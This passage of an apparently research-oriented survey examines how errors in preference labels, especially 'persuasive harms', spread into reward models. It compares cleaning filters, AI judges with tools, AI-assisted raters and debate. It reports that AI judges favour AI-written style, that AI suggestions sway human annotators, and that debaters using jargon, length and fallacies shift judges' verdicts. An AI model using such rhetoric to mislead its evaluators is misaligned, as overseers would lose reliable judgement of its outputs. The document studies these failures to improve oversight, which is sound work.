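Even the weaker detector more than doubles the number of corrections and brings the error rate on persuasive harms below one half. But this average can be misleading. If the detector mainly misses pairs in which the text only implies the harm, 60% of the labels on those pairs are still wrong, and a model that can recognise those pairs will learn the wrong preference for them. Checking unflagged pairs at random is a slow way to find this out, because with the better detector only about two in every 100 are persuasive harms.

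*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the data behind a family of reward models, suggests a faster search. Its developers test the current reward model on human-verified labels, then search the unverified data for pairs similar to the ones it gets wrong. Because the search starts from verified errors, it can find regions of the data where the model is confidently wrong.

*RLTHF* instead uses reward margin, the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, to select pairs for people to label. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The method keeps labels with large margins, reverses those that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and sends pairs nearer the middle to people. Over several rounds, accuracy on Anthropic's HH data rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, with people labelling only 6% of the data. Each human label added 15.9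 times as much accuracy as it would have on a randomly chosen pair.

This efficiency depends on the first labeller being right about the pairs that are easy for it. Suppose an AI judge mislabelled 95% of persuasive harms. The reward model would learn the same error, the wrong labels would have wide margins, and the method would reverse the few correct ones. RLTHF includes a human check on a sample of the wide-margin pairs, but the sample covers less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, that is fewer than ten, and even a sample of ten would have about a 35% chance of containing no persuasive harm.

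Experts also make mistakes. If they mislabel 5% of pairs, independently of the annotators' errors, relabelling the 1,000 persuasive pairs leaves 50 wrong labels. Relabelling the plain pairs gains nothing, because the annotators are already as accurate as the experts on those. If persuasive writing leads the experts to mislabel 40% of the persuasive pairs, 400 wrong labels remain, and the model learns only a weak preference for the safe response.

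A developer with a much smaller budget could have experts relabel 100 persuasive pairs and drop the other 900, which would leave no wrong labels in the stratum. The 100 pairs may not be enough to teach the distinction, but they would at least support what the model learns from plain harms instead of opposing it.

### Filters that compare labels with a model

Expert labels are expensive, so many developers use a model to choose which pairs to drop. A reward-margin filter drops the pairs with the lowest g, the model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the recorded loser. A loss filter drops those with the highest −log σ(g), which are the same pairs, and an agreement filter drops every pair with a negative g. Which of these rules a developer uses matters less than which model computes g.

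In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split the data in half, train a model on each half with DPO, and use it to calculate losses on the other half. They repeat this three times, average the losses and drop the pairs with the highest average loss. This prevents a model from memorising the labels it checks, but both halves contain the same consistent errors, so a model trained on one half can fail to flag them in the other.

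In the 10,000-pair example, such a model would give the safe response a probability of 95% on plain harms and 40% on persuasive ones. The 450 wrong labels on plain harms would have the highest losses, followed by the 400 correct labels on persuasive harms and then the 600 wrong labels on persuasive harms.

| Share of pairs dropped | Overall error rate afterwards | Persuasive pairs left | Correct labels among them |
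|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5% | 1,000 | 40% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 950 | 37% |
| 10% | 5.0% | 450 | 0% |
| 15% | 0% | 0 | None left |

The overall error rate falls at every step, but dropping 10% of the pairs deletes every correct label on persuasive harms and keeps 450 wrong ones. Hölder-DPO does much the same when used as a filter. Dropping 15% removes the wrong labels too, which is probably safer, although the dataset would then contain nothing about persuasive harms.

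A filter can also delete correct labels because they are hard to learn. Dropping the hardest half of UltraFeedback improved win rates on a general benchmark by 9–16%, but when Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the hardest 40% of labels in a smaller dataset, performance did not recover. They conclude that hard pairs often exceed a model's capacity and need not be mislabelled. Consistent with this, the best share of the data to keep rose with model size, from 64% at 3 billion parameters to 81% at 14 billion. Subtle harms are likely to be among the hardest pairs, and losing them would barely affect scores on a general benchmark. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes keeping ambiguous pairs and training on them differently, but acknowledges that systematic errors in the ratings would remain a risk.

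Another option is to use models that never saw the dataset's labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compares 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. One method scores each pair with six publicly available reward models and flags the label if most of them score the rejected response higher. The table shows the average score that another reward model gave to responses from language models trained on the cleaned data. Without cleaning, the scores were 6.3 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 6.0 for HH.

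| What flags a label | PKU-SafeRLHF, removed | PKU-SafeRLHF, reversed | HH, removed | HH, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o prefers the rejected response | 6.9 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Low margin in reward models trained on the same labels | 6.5 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Most of six public reward models disagree | 8.5 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 7.0 |
| All six public reward models disagree | 3.3 | 3.2 | 6.3 | 6.8 |

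Across the four datasets, removing flagged pairs scored higher than reversing their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. Yeh and Li inspected some of the flagged pairs and found that many had vague prompts, which reversing the label cannot fix, and that some labels were correct. Reversal reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the flagged labels are wrong. Song and colleagues flagged 8,500 HH labels, and if Gemini's assessments of them are right, reversing them all would correct about 2,750 and could spoil about 5,750.

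The scores are less reliable than they appear. The unanimous rule removes a pair only if all six reward models reject its label, so the majority rule removes all the same pairs and more. Yet on PKU-SafeRLHF the unanimous rule roughly halved the score while the majority rule raised it by a third, which label quality alone can hardly explain. The reward-margin result is also the best of four cutoffs, and the other three did worse than no cleaning. Yeh and Li acknowledge that without verified labels they cannot measure how many errors a filter misses or how many correct labels it removes. A developer with a trusted sample can measure both, and should do so separately for each stratum.

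### Asking about harm separately

The alternative to repairing labels is to change the task so that annotators make fewer errors. If this brings their error rate on persuasive harms below one half, adding votes starts to make the majority label more accurate.

One simple change is to ask separate questions about harm and quality. *Preferred, Not Safer* uses clinicians' safety scores to correct their votes, reversing a vote if the clinician gave the rejected answer a higher score for harmlessness or accuracy. Such contradictions were rare, so this method changes at most 6.1% of the labels, and it cannot correct errors caused by a danger the clinician overlooked.

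The rule can also introduce errors, because a higher score on either criterion is enough. Suppose a clinician prefers an answer scored +1 for harmlessness and 0 for accuracy over one scored −1 and +1. The rule makes the second answer the winner because it is more accurate, even though the clinician scored it as harmful. Comparing harmlessness first, and accuracy only to break ties, would avoid this.

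### Rules and fact-checking tools

Clearer instructions can improve an AI judge's accuracy almost as much as web search. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges on pairs of long factual answers, one of which contained errors that the researchers had inserted. With a one-line instruction to pick the better answer, GPT-4o was right 63% of the time. A more detailed prompt, which told it to write its own answer first, raised that to 78%. Adding web search raised accuracy to 81% with the short prompt and 80% with the detailed one, so search made little difference when the prompt was detailed. People working without assistance chose correctly in 76.8% of the cases they did not call a tie.

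Difficult programming problems were a majority-wrong region in the same study. Every AI judge without tools preferred the incorrect solution more often than the correct one, possibly because an AI model had written the incorrect solutions and the judges favoured its style. Letting the judges run the code raised one judge's accuracy from 38% to 72%, which no number of extra votes from judges without tools would have done.

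Tools also introduce errors. On simple programming tasks, which the judges already handled well, running the code lowered accuracy by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues inspected 30 failures on tasks outside the tools' intended use. In nine, the system had chosen the wrong tool, sometimes checking facts when it should have preferred a refusal for safety reasons. A fact-checker can catch a dangerous dose in a medical answer, but it would pass accurate instructions for making a weapon. The labelling policy therefore has to establish whether a request should be answered before anyone checks the answer's facts.

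For human raters, it matters how much of the AI's opinion they see. Jain and colleagues gave raters different parts of an AI fact-checker's output on 280 sentences about which it was unsure:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Below the unassisted rate |

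Only the evidence helped raters without doing harm. The AI's full output (its reasoning, verdict and confidence) helped most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did worse than they would have alone. The benefit of evidence disappeared with practice. Accuracy without assistance rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last. By the last round, the evidence made no significant difference and the full output lowered accuracy.

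Jain and colleagues had most success when the AI judged the sentences on which it was confident and people judged the rest with the evidence shown to them. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Like RLTHF, it would miss harms about which the AI is confidently wrong.

Asking people to review AI labels is a riskier shortcut. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, suggested labels made the 410 annotators more confident but no faster. When the researchers graded AI models against the resulting labels, the models appeared more accurate because the annotators had adopted the models' answers.

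### Critiques and debates

AI models can also point out flaws to annotators. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites earlier work in which AI critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. But help from a single model is of limited use to people who cannot judge its advice. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people answered difficult questions with help from a chatbot they knew was usually right. They reached 71% accuracy, below the 75% that the AI scored alone. Showing them arguments for both answers made no significant difference overall, although it helped when the AI was wrong. In a second study, people who researched an AI's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

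Debate goes further by having two AI models argue for opposite answers and respond to each other. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Because the adviser group started ten points higher, the final gap of about nine points is a fairer measure of debate's benefit than the 16-point rise.

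Debate also made voting useful. Groups of participants voted for the right answer 43.1% of the time before reading a debate and 62.5% of the time afterwards. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy further. AI judges gained much less, and one small model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Increasing a panel of AI judges from three to seven did not significantly improve its accuracy.

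Debate may be less helpful to people who start out wrong. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved accuracy on COVID-19 claims by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% among sceptics, who more often misjudged the claims at first.

Relabelling through debate can also fail, because persuasive writing can mislead the judge again. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing meant to influence later judgement. These tactics shifted verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. Of the manipulated debates, the researchers kept only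 those that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates may mislead people less.

Nobody has tested debate on persuasive harms in preference data, but a rough calculation shows how small its margin above 50% accuracy could be. If debate raised annotators' accuracy on these harms from 40% to 56%, a majority of three would be right 59% of the time and a majority of five 61%. If rhetoric on the harmful side then lowered annotators' accuracy by 8.6 points, to about 47%, extra votes would make the labels worse, as they do at 40%.

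A developer should therefore try any aid on trusted pairs from the affected stratum before paying for a full round of labelling. Detecting a fall in the error rate from 60% to 45% takes about 170 pairs labelled with the aid and 170 labelled without it. Like a test of an objective, the trial should include pairs in which the persuasive response is the safe one.
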